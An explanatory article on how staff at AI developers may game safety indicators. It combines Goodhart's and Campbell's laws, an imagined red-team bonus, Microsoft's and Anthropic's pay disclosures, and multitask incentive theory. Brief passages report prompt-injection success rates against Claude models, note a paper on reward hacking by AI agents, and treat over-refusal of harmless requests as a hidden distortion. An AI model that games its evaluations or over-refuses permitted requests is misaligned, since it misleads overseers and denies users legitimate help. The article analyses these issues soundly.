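# Gaming of measurable safety indicators in AI developers' performance assessment

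## What counts as a safety indicator, and what it means to game one

A safety indicator is a number that people take as a sign of how safe a model, product or organisation is. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers produce many of them, such as a model's failure rate on safety tests or the number of incidents in a quarter. A company can use these numbers to judge its executives, teams and staff. People whose pay, promotion or standing depends on an indicator have a reason to improve it, and some ways of doing so do nothing for safety. Gaming an indicator means improving it to gain such rewards, without a matching improvement in safety.

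There is little direct evidence from AI developers about how their staff respond to rewards tied to safety indicators. Schools, police forces and factories have rewarded measured results for much longer, and economists have theories about the effects, but these findings and theories may not apply to a company that trains language models. It therefore matters whether a claim about gaming is based on AI developers' own records, evidence from other sectors or theory.

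### An imagined team

Suppose an AI developer employs a team to make its chatbot resist misuse. The company evaluates the team by the chatbot's attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that get it to do something forbidden. For each release, the company draws 500 attack prompts at random from a large pool that the team itself maintains, and sends each one to the chatbot once. A second model, the judge, marks whether each answer breaks the rules.

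Of the 500 attacks, 30 succeeded against last year's release, a rate of 6%. The company promises every team member a bonus of 20% of salary if the rate for this year's release is 4% or lower, and no bonus otherwise. Twenty attacks succeed against the new release, a rate of exactly 4%, so the company pays the bonuses.

The 4% line is a threshold, a cut-off at which a rating or payment changes abruptly. One more successful attack would have cost each member the whole bonus.

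### Three kinds of indicator

The team's attack success rate is a model test score, which is a result from putting a model through prepared tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports similar scores for a real model, taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The scores are for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as invisible text on a web page. Attackers had a success rate of 0% across 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

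Some indicators count events, such as incidents, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and the findings of red teams, the people a developer asks to attack its own systems. For example, a developer might count the confirmed cases per quarter in which its released chatbot helped a user with a forbidden task. Such a count is more closely tied to real harm than a test score is, but it includes only events that somebody notices and reports. For red-team findings, it isn't clear whether a higher count is good or bad, since a long list can come from a vulnerable model or from a diligent red team.

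Developers can also measure work done, such as reviews finished, the time staff take to fix a known weakness, or the staff and computing power assigned to safety. A typical indicator is the share of pre-release safety reviews that staff complete by the deadline. Staff control these numbers more directly than the other indicators, and they are the weakest evidence of the result, because a reviewer can finish on time by reading carelessly. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives a parallel from software, where counting the lines of code a programmer writes is easier than judging how well the code performs. Manheim thinks organisations too often measure what is easy, partly because better data cost more.

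### From a number to a rating

The imagined bonus is an example of formula-based assessment, in which a rule fixed in advance turns measured results into a rating or payment. Once the company has the attack success rate, it can calculate the bonus without anyone judging the team's work. In discretionary assessment, a person or committee uses judgment to decide the rating after the period ends.

A company can also choose a scheme between these two extremes. It could split the team's 20% bonus so that 12% depends on the 4% threshold and a committee awards up to 8% after reading the year's incident reports and talking to other teams. It could add a clawback, which recovers pay already awarded if later evidence shows that the team had not earned it. Relying on judgment has its own weakness, because staff may turn to influence activities, which means spending effort on pleasing or persuading the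 assessor instead of on the work.

A company's description of its scheme is not enough to determine where the scheme falls on the range. Manheim points out that promotions may depend on metrics in theory while managers choose when to apply them. Managers then use the metrics to justify decisions they made on other grounds, and the assessment is discretionary in practice.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

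Two observations from the 1970s come up in almost every discussion of gaming, and neither was about safety.

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. Charles Goodhart, a monetary economist at the Bank of England, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of his 1975 paper. According to his account of what went wrong, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks wanted to control inflation and needed an intermediate target that was easier to manage. Each bank targeted the measure of money that had kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for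 the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated this as a general law: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and by his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He told Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for this "throwaway line" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) kept the original wording. The law describes a tendency, so it does not imply that every target is worthless.

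The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the spread of auditing in British universities, and restates a line from Keith Hoskin's 1996 chapter on accountability. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that Strathern's sentence concerned examination performance. Her wording is blunter than Goodhart's and omits his "tend to".

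The American social scientist Donald Campbell set out Campbell's law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how governments evaluate their programmes. He argued that the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more "apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" that the indicator is supposed to track.

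Campbell's cases cover all three kinds of indicator. In Texarkana, a school system paid contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test. In some American police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, officers left complaints unrecorded or recorded them only after solving the crime. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and one researcher believed they confessed to some they had not committed. Staff at an employment office that rated them by the number of cases they handled conducted quick, ineffective interviews. Campbell took this evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal".

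Campbell's law and Goodhart's law overlap but differ. According to Manheim, Campbell was interested in how people come to exploit a metric, and Goodhart in how an inference about a system fails when the system's rules change. Such an inference can fail without anyone cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, add that Campbell arguably had the idea first, and that writers now use Goodhart's name for several distinct mechanisms, which may make the term ambiguous.

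*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI agents, distinguishes two ways of gaming. In its "Goodhart regime", the agent shifts effort towards whatever the evaluation covers but leaves the evaluation alone. In its "Campbell regime", the agent's behaviour degrades the evaluation itself. The paper's results for the Campbell regime are conjectures, and it does not cover human staff, but the distinction fits the imagined team well. Members might harden the chatbot only against the types of attack in the pool. Economists call this the multitask problem, where effort shifts towards measured tasks in a job that also has unmeasured ones. The company can respond by widening the pool. Members might instead quietly remove difficult prompts from the pool. Widening it would then help much less, because the team decides what stays in.

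AI developers know Goodhart's law well, mostly from training models. OpenAI wrote in a GPT-3-era post that it has to grapple with the law whenever it trains a model towards a stand-in for a goal that is expensive to measure. In its work on tasks such as summarisation, training against the stand-in beyond a certain point made performance on the real goal fall. These results come from models under training, so they are not direct evidence of how employees behave when their bonus depends on a score.

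### Four reasons an indicator can move

The imagined team's rate fell from 6% to 4%. This may be a real improvement, with the new chatbot better at resisting the attacks that people actually use, including ones the team has never seen.

Chance could also have lowered the score. With only 500 attacks per release, the count would vary from one draw to the next even if the model stayed the same. If both releases had a true rate of 5%, the new one would still score 4% or lower about 18% of the time, and the team would earn its reward. If both had a true rate of 6%, this would happen about 3% of the time. A perfect score can also involve luck. If the 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5 were independent trials, a model that gave way to 2.3% of such attacks would still have a 5% chance of resisting all of them.

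Larger samples reduce this problem, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the bigger problem is systematic mismeasurement, which larger samples do not fix. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacks testers choose, the conditions they run them under, what counts as success and how they combine repeated attempts. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

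Published results show how much the conditions matter. According to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the imagined company changed the setting or the number of attempts between releases, the team's rate could fall sharply even if the chatbot stayed the same.

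A shift of that sort is a distortion, meaning any gap between what the indicator rewards and what safety requires, whether or not anyone intends it. The attack success rate has another distortion built in, because a chatbot that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. The team's bonus rule does not penalize over-refusal, a model's refusal of harmless requests, although safety does not require a chatbot to turn away a pharmacist with a question about doses. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most studies of this kind of attack equate safety with refusal, and that researchers increasingly question the equation. Anthropic reported a trade-off of this kind on cyber-related tests, where its model Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. A bonus tied only to attack success would have rewarded the more reliable refusals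 and ignored the increase in over-refusal. Nothing suggests that anyone was gaming a target in this case, and Anthropic published both findings.

The team could also game the indicator deliberately. It could delete from the pool the prompts that beat last year's model, or train the new model on the pool until it recognises those prompts and little else. Gaming differs from unintended distortion in its motive. If an engineer removes the hard prompts by accident while clearing out old ones, the indicator is distorted, but removing them to secure the bonus is gaming. People may not be clear about their own motives. Manheim writes that employees almost always analyse the system they work under, and that their motivation to get round its intent can be intentional or unintentional.

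Any of the four explanations, alone or combined, could account for the same 4%. The company sees only the fall of two percentage points and has to work out how much of it came from each cause.

In theory, the division is possible if an assessor knows enough about the incentives to inflate. In the model of Hennessy and Goodhart, a statistician predicts an outcome from reported data, and the people who report can inflate a figure by an amount *a*. Inflation has a cost to them, in the simplest version *ca*²/2, and each unit of it raises the prediction by a weight *β*. Their best choice is then *a* = *β*/*c*, so they inflate more when the figure carries more weight or is easier to falsify. A statistician who knows both *β* and *c* can calculate the inflation in advance and subtract it. People still inflate, at a cost to themselves, but the subtraction cancels the effect. The imagined company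 knows the weight because it wrote the bonus rule. It does not know the cost, which depends on how easily the team could alter the pool unnoticed and how much doing so would trouble its members' consciences.

The company would need evidence beyond the rate. Repeating the draw with more prompts would reduce the effect of chance, and a set of harmless requests would show whether the chatbot refuses too much. A held-out test, which is kept from the people and models whose results it measures, would show whether the chatbot's resistance extends beyond the pool. None of these tests would establish motive. If the chatbot did well on the pool and badly on the held-out test, the company would know that the 4% overstated its safety, but it would still have to find out who had changed the pool or the training data, and why.

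Detecting gaming also requires someone who wants to find it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust AI companies "checking their own homework", and they want auditors' criteria protected against gaming. They are writing about whole companies, but the imagined team also checks its own work, because it maintains the pool that determines its bonus. Its managers may not be much better placed to check it. In the account reposted as *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may let manipulation pass when they notice it so that they can claim a success. An executive who chose the 4% target, and whose own review improves when the team meets it, has little reason to ask how the team did so.

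## How safety enters pay and performance reviews at AI developers

The imagined team's bonus depended on a single test score. Much of the written record on pay and performance reviews at real developers comes from securities filings, which cover a few senior executives in detail but contain very little about other staff.

Microsoft, which builds AI models, links part of its executives' bonuses to cybersecurity. This is only one part of AI safety, since a developer with a secure network could still release a chatbot that helps users with forbidden tasks.

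Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) gives the details for the fiscal year from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025. A listed American company sends its shareholders a proxy statement before they vote at the annual meeting, explaining what the top executives earned and why.

### Microsoft's security bonus

Chief executive Satya Nadella had a salary of $2.5 million and a target bonus of 300% of salary, or $7.5 million. A formula based on revenue and operating income determined 70% of the bonus, and the other 30% was discretionary. The independent board members rated Nadella in three equally weighted categories, on a scale that ran to 200%.

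Security was a new category that year. Microsoft merged two older categories to make room for it, saying it wanted to emphasise how critical senior leaders' work on cybersecurity was. The board rated Nadella at 140% for security, the lowest of his three ratings.

| Part of the bonus | Weight | Result | Target | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $5,250,000 | $6,142,500 |
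| Security | 10% | 140% | $750,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $750,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $750,000 | $1,162,500 |
| Total | 100% | 127.4% | $7,500,000 | $9,555,000 |

Security therefore paid Nadella $1.05 million, which was $300,000 above its target.

An outsider can check the financial part of this bonus because Microsoft published a minimum, a target and a maximum for each financial measure. Revenue, as the plan defines it, was $289.18 billion against a target of $290.64 billion, and operating income was $128.84 billion against a target of $122.75 billion. The payouts fit a straight line from 50% at the minimum through 100% at the target to 200% at the maximum, which gives 95.81% for revenue and 138.18% for operating income, an average of 117%.

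Microsoft published reasons for the 140% security rating but no rule for turning them into a number, so nobody can reproduce the rating. The same reasons would have fitted 120% or 160% just as well.

### The reasons for the rating

Microsoft listed five achievements under security:

- Nadella led the Secure Future Initiative, the company's cybersecurity programme, and devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to it.
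- The company made "quantifiable progress" on all six parts of the initiative, which include hardening its identity systems and responding faster to threats.
- Nadella managed teams and challenges in ways that improved trust and collaboration with customers, and launched a programme for sharing intelligence with European governments and non-profits.
- He worked with government leaders to coordinate responses to new threats.
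- Microsoft gave cybersecurity help to more non-profit organisations, including over 700 rural hospitals in the United States.

The figure of 34,000 engineers measures the resources committed. Launching a programme and meeting government leaders are activities, and the hospital figure counts the organisations that received help but doesn't show whether attackers broke into fewer of them. Progress on the initiative comes closest to an outcome, because better-secured systems should be harder to break into. Microsoft called that progress quantifiable but gave no figure for it. The list doesn't include the number of breaches, the number of customers affected or the time staff took to fix known weaknesses.

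One argument for rewarding effort here is that the number of breaches in a year depends partly on chance, such as whether a very skilled attacker targets the company. Counting breaches could therefore penalize a careful company or reward a careless one. But effort is weak evidence that the systems are secure. The engineers may have worked on the wrong things, and shareholders can't tell from the list whether they did.

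Some achievements also count more than once. Microsoft cited what appears to be the same European security programme under both security and culture. It also cited 15% revenue growth in support of the product rating, although Nadella had already earned money for revenue through the formula. A discretionary assessment can cover what a formula misses, but it adds less when assessors reuse results already rewarded under the formula.

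The board drew part of its evidence from people with an interest in the result, including Nadella's own evaluation of his performance and the company's, and senior executives' views of his leadership. This is an ordinary way to review a chief executive, and nothing in the proxy statement suggests that anyone misled the board. However, the method leaves room for influence activities, because a chief executive can choose which achievements to present.

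The rating could also miss security failures because of timing. The board assessed the year that ended on 30 June 2025, but intruders can stay in a network for months before anyone notices them. If attackers broke in during the spring and Microsoft found them in the autumn, the board could have settled the bonus without knowing about the breach. A breach that began in July 2025 would count towards the next year's assessment, even if the weakness behind it was older.

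AI safety in the wider sense plays a much smaller part in the assessment. One of the six reasons for the culture rating was Nadella's leadership on AI policy, including the promotion of responsible AI, listed alongside recycling rates and donations to schools. The growth of the AI business played a far larger part in the product category, which received the highest of the three ratings. There the board cited new data centres, more than 100 million monthly users of the Copilot apps and 70,000 customers for a service that helps companies build AI agents.

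Half of the bonus for each of Microsoft's four other named executives depended on judgment, compared with 30% for Nadella. Finance chief Amy Hood, sales chief Judson Althoff and president Brad Smith all scored 156.67% on this half, and marketing chief Takeshi Numoto scored 140%. Microsoft gave no separate security ratings for them. If the three categories counted equally, as they did for Nadella, security made up about a sixth of their bonuses. The reasons given for the scores again describe work, such as Hood directing investment towards security and Smith aligning resources to support the Secure Future Initiative. All five executives finished well above target on the discretionary part. It would take several years of ratings to show whether the board ever marks anyone down.

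### How much of Nadella's pay depended on security

Windows Central (2025) put Nadella's total pay for the year at $96.5 million, about $84 million of it in stock. The $1.05 million for security was about 1.1% of the total. The share was similar in the original plan, where security was $750,000, or 1.25%, of the $60 million in salary, target bonus and target stock award.

The stock award had a target value of $50 million, and security was not among its measures. Its size depends on revenue growth in four parts of the business, weighted as follows: Azure (35%), Microsoft's other cloud services (35%), consumer services (15%) and Xbox content (15%). Microsoft then multiplies the result by between 75% and 150%, depending on how its three-year shareholder returns compare with those of other S&P 500 companies.

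Under these rules, Nadella could gain far more from Microsoft's shareholder returns than from his security rating. If his stock award was on course to pay exactly its target, a rise in Microsoft's returns from the middle of the index to the 80th percentile would increase the award by half, or $25 million before any change in the share price. Raising his security rating from 100% to the maximum of 200% would add $750,000 to his cash bonus. The bonus also depended on operating income. Another $1.8 billion of operating income, an increase of 1.4%, would have earned him about $300,000, as much as his above-target security rating did.

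A serious breach could still cost a chief executive far more than a bonus, by depressing the share price or ending the executive's career. The new category may also matter as a signal to the rest of the company, which is roughly how Microsoft presented it. It is a weak financial incentive, but theory suggests that this reduces gaming. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people inflate a figure less when it carries less weight, so the rating gave Nadella little financial reason to game it, but also little to improve security.

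### Microsoft in 2026

Microsoft filed its next proxy statement in October 2026. Nadella's pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million, according to *Microsoft nominates Stripe’s Collison to its board and trims Nadella’s pay* (Constantin, 2026). The fall was in stock. His stock awards were $77.5 million, while his cash bonus rose from $9.56 million to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, which relays figures from the Seattle Times.

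Constantin also cites a report by The Information that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced the cash bonus. This is hard to reconcile with the bonus growing by about $745,000. In the 2025 scheme, Xbox revenue growth was a measure for the stock award but not a separate measure in the cash formula, so The Information may have confused the two.

The board's second security rating cannot be calculated from the totals. But if the target, the 10% weight and the 200% ceiling all stayed the same, even a perfect rating would have added only $450,000 to the previous year's payment, so at least $295,000 of the increase must have come from something other than the security rating.

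Microsoft has raised the stakes of performance ratings for ordinary employees in its Azure division. Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model* describes a memo, first reported by Bloomberg, from Arun Ulagaratchagan, the executive in charge of Azure. Employees with the highest ratings will receive extra stock, and those who fall below expectations will have to attend formal discussions with their managers. Ulagaratchagan wrote that pay for performance works only if managers are "equally rigorous on both sides". The article does not give the rating criteria, so it is unclear how much security counts. To the extent that it does, Azure engineers now have more to gain from a good security record, including one that only looks good.

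### Anthropic's stock awards

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety mainly in terms of the company's purpose and who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

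Press accounts of the filing describe pay that depends heavily on stock. Chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 package was worth about $17.96 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). It included a salary of $654,167, stock options worth $4.03 million and $9.26 million in restricted stock units, which become shares once the holder meets certain conditions. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, received the same salary, and her options and stock units had the same values.

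The restricted stock units have two conditions. They vest over time, so the holder earns the right to them in stages, and the registration statement for the share sale had to take effect. A twelfth of Dario Amodei's units were due to vest on 20 February 2026, with more to follow each quarter. Financial Express reports similar terms for the units that finance chief Krishna Rao received in 2026, which require him to stay employed and depend on the same registration.

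Other employees have comparable terms. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) explains that the time condition on most of their awards takes four years to satisfy. The other condition, which the article calls "performance-based", is met when the registration statement takes effect and does not depend on safety targets, an employee's work or a model's test results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each in November 2026, so the offering on which these awards depended went ahead.

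Neither of the vesting conditions, time and a share sale, is a safety indicator. Safety may still affect pay earlier, when managers and directors decide whom to promote or how much stock to grant.

Stock also creates an incentive, since in theory an employee with a large holding gains from whatever raises the share price. Dario Amodei's 1,717,000 units from 2025, which the filing valued at $9.26 million, would be worth about $142.5 million at the offering price. Safety can help the share price, because a public failure may drive away customers or bring lawsuits. But making the company's models safer can also cost it money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in the filing that the company's structure may lead to choices that hurt its finances, soon or years later, and lower the value of its stock. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model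 for safety reasons, employees paid in stock would bear part of the cost. This incentive may be weaker for the seven co-founders, who have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity.

Restrictions on selling shares could make employees care more about problems that emerge later. Mint reports that employees may sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. These rules are meant to prevent insider trading, but they also stop someone who learns of an undisclosed safety problem from quickly selling everything, so that person will probably still own shares if the problem becomes public.

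Anthropic has also separated some of its overseers from the company's financial results. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic describes as "financially disinterested", can elect a majority of the board. Financial Express reports that the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual fee. Outside directors on the board are less separated from the company's results, because they will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock.

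Vas Narasimhan, a director who is also chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee that oversees executive pay. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. He could therefore use what he learns about incidents when discussing bonuses or stock grants. This assessment would be discretionary, and outsiders would find it hard to observe unless the company explained its decisions, as Microsoft did.

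### AI goals at other listed companies

When companies in other industries put AI into executive pay, they mostly reward its use. *AI in Incentive Plans* (Haggerty, 2026) reports that Pearl Meyer, a pay consultancy where Haggerty is a managing director, reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026. The firm found 58 companies, about 2%, that included AI in their executive incentives.

Only 12% of the 58 companies, or about seven, had an explicit AI measure. Another 60% included AI in broader goals for technology or business transformation, and 28% considered it when assessing individual executives. Most rewarded adopting AI, building skills or making progress in reorganising work. Few tied pay to financial results from AI.

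One industrial company gave a weight of roughly 5% to the adoption and use of AI, and dropped an environmental, social and governance measure to make room for it. Another organisation's goals for an executive included setting guidelines for the use of AI and managing its risks. These goals are closer to safety, but they concern using AI tools responsibly rather than making a model safe to release.

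The review does not show how common safety-linked pay is. It looked for AI in incentive plans, so it may not have counted a cybersecurity category like Microsoft's or a factory's injury rate. Also, most listed companies use AI without developing advanced models.

Haggerty identifies a measurement problem that AI developers also face. A bonus for deploying AI may reward executives for rolling out tools that get little use. A bonus for completing safety reviews could similarly lead to reviews that staff finish on time but nobody acts on. Haggerty advises companies that cannot measure their AI results credibly to use qualitative assessment for now, but accepts that this approach is more subjective and relies more on management's judgment.

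### Pressure from shareholders and outside groups

Shareholders can ask for safety-linked pay by putting a proposal to the annual meeting. The agendas for Microsoft's December 2025 and December 2026 meetings include no such proposal. The 2025 agenda had six shareholder proposals, including requests for reports on censorship in generative AI, oversight of AI data use and human rights. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists four for the meeting on 8 December 2026, covering climate disclosures, human rights checks, data operations in conflict regions and whether one person should be both chair and chief executive. The board recommends voting against all four.

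At Meta, activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, The Straits Times reported. The agreement shows that a safety problem can eventually become very expensive for shareholders, though it is not evidence about Meta's bonuses. That cost may come long after a company has paid annual bonuses for the years in which the problem grew.

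The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, asks developers in the 2026 edition to commit to quantitative thresholds. Publishing these thresholds would make it easier for outsiders to see whether a developer had kept its commitments. It would also give boards ready-made targets for formula-based bonuses, so a number that a company chose for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release could also determine someone's pay.

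## Why paying for one measure shifts effort away from others

The multitask problem can leave important work undone even if nobody cheats. Suppose the team both hardens the chatbot against attacks already in the pool and searches for kinds of attack nobody has tried. Only the hardening lowers the attack success rate.

The standard theory of this problem comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). The paper begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the narrow skills that the tests cover, and preferred a fixed wage. Earlier economic models gave the worker a single task, so they could not represent the opponents' argument.

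### The imagined team in numbers

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a version of the theory that needs little more than school algebra. The team's effort is a list, *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂), where *a*₁ is effort spent on hardening and *a*₂ is effort spent on searching. The true value of the work to the company is *f*·*a*, the sum of each activity's effort multiplied by its value per unit. If *f* = (3, 4) in thousands of dollars, a unit of hardening is worth $3,000 and a unit of searching $4,000.

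The company cannot measure true value, so it can base pay only on an indicator, *g*·*a*, here a resistance score that rises as the attack success rate falls. With *g* = (5, 0), each unit of hardening adds 5 points and searching adds none. Manheim makes the same point about schools. If reading and arithmetic each make up 50% of the measured outcomes, science and art make up 0%.

The burden of effort on the team is (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2, so each further unit is more tiring than the last. Pay is a salary plus *b* times the indicator. This constant rate per point replaces the 4% threshold, so the model leaves out the effects specific to a cut-off.

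An extra unit of hardening earns the team 5*b* and costs it about *a*₁, the amount of hardening it already does, so the team stops at *a*₁ = 5*b*. Searching earns nothing, so the team does none of it (*a*₂ = 0).

The company's best rate maximises the surplus, which is true value minus the cost of effort. The salary can then divide the surplus so that both sides gain. Here the surplus is 15*b* − 12.5*b*², which is highest at *b* = 0.6. For any *f* and *g*, the team's effort on each activity is *b* times the matching entry of *g*, so the surplus is *b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²(*g*·*g*)/2. The best rate is therefore *b* = (*f*·*g*)/(*g*·*g*).

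At this rate of $600 a point, the team does 3 units of hardening and no searching. The indicator reads 15, the true value is $9,000 and the surplus is $4,500. If the company could pay for true value directly, the team would do 3 units of hardening and 4 of searching. That would produce $25,000 of true value at a cost of $12,500, leaving a surplus of $12,500. The indicator would still read 15, because searching does not affect it.

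The share of the surplus that is lost depends on the angle *θ* between *f* and *g*, drawn as arrows from the same point. The best possible surplus under the bonus is ½|*f*|²cos²*θ*, where |*f*| is the length of *f*. In the example, |*f*| is 5 and cos *θ* is 0.6, so the company gets 36% of the 12.5 that it could have had. It would get all of it if the arrows pointed the same way and none if they were at right angles.

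### Adding a way to inflate the score

Suppose the team has a third activity, inflation, which raises the score without improving safety, such as training the chatbot to recognise the exact prompts in the pool. The lists become *f* = (3, 4, 0) and *g* = (5, 0, 5). A unit of inflation adds as many points as a unit of hardening and takes the same effort, so the team does equal amounts of each.

| Case | Rate *b* | Effort (harden, search, inflate) | Indicator | True value | Surplus |
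|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays for true value | – | 3, 4, 0 | 15 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Bonus on the score, no inflation possible | 0.6 | 3, 0, 0 | 15 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Inflation possible, rate unchanged | 0.6 | 3, 0, 3 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Inflation possible, best rate | 0.3 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 | 15 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

If the company does not know about the third activity and leaves the rate at 0.6, the indicator doubles to 30 while the true value stays at 9. This looks like a success, but the cost of the effort now equals the value it produces, so the surplus is zero. A company that does know will halve the rate to 0.3. The team then inflates less but also hardens less, so the true value falls to 4.5 and the surplus is 2.25.

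A score of 15 can therefore correspond to a true value of 25, 9 or 4.5, and a company that looked only at the score could not tell which.

Both kinds of loss have happened outside AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Gibbons describes how the retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised. The plan rewarded persuading customers as well as fixing cars, much as the team's bonus rewards inflation as well as hardening. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears dropped the plan in 1992.

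### Why correlation is a poor guide

The indicator that has correlated best with safety in the past can be the wrong one to reward. The economist George Baker showed why, and Gibbons illustrates the point with a company division whose earnings are highly correlated with the share price because both rise in a boom and fall in a recession. A manager paid on earnings still has a reason to neglect long-term work, which affects the share price but not this year's earnings.

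A safety indicator can mislead in the same way. Suppose a new attack method spreads online, and both the team's attack success rate and the real misuse of its chatbot go up. When the company blocks the method, both go down. Over several years the two would be closely correlated, whatever the team did with its time. The correlation would not show whether a bonus tied to the rate would lead the team to search for new attacks. That depends on the angle between *f* and *g*, which describe the effects of the team's actions.

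*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion corresponds to the angle between two vectors, one showing how each kind of effort affects the measure and the other showing how it affects the employer's actual objective. Risk is the random variation in the measure, which matters because most people dislike uncertain pay and want to be compensated for it. In the classic model with one task and no distortion, Gibbons gives the best rate of pay per unit of measured output as 1/(1 + *rσ*²*c*″), where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the variance of the noise and *c*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more tiring. With no noise the rate is 1, so the worker receives the full value of any extra output. If *rσ*²*c*″ equals 1, the rate falls to a half.

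Noise and distortion need different remedies. Doubling the number of test prompts would make the team's score less noisy but would not turn the arrow *g* towards *f*. Paying outside experts to devise new attacks might reduce the distortion, but the results would probably vary more from year to year, depending on which experts took part.

Baker had reached a similar conclusion in 1992 with a different model. In that model, the worker knows which situation they are in but the employer doesn't, so a bonus leads the worker to put effort into the wrong situations. For example, an engineer might know that a particular fix will raise the score but hardly matter to real users. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is mathematically the same as having several tasks, and that the employer again does best to weaken the incentive.

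### When a plain salary does better

In the worked example, some bonus is always better than none, because people in the model work only for the bonus and a team on a plain salary would do nothing. Gibbons also notes that the simple cost formula leaves out competition between tasks for a worker's attention. More hardening therefore does not make searching harder, and the bonus fails to encourage searching but does not reduce it.

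Holmstrom and Milgrom change both assumptions. In their model, workers enjoy work up to some limit and divide a single pool of attention between tasks.

Suppose the team is happy to work 40 hours a week for its salary and does not mind how it divides them between hardening and searching. Suppose also that the value of the work is the hours of hardening multiplied by the hours of searching, so neither is useful without the other. On a plain salary, the company can ask for 20 hours of each and get a value of 400. If it adds a bonus for the score, however small, the team gains from every hour it moves from searching to hardening, so it moves them all. The team may also work longer, perhaps 45 hours, but the value of its work is then 45 × 0 = 0.

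This is a numerical example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition, that a fixed wage is better than any bonus when the unmeasured work is essential. The proposition holds even if workers do not mind risk. However, it relies on the extreme assumptions that workers have no preference between spending an hour on one task or the other, and that the measured work is worth nothing without the unmeasured work.

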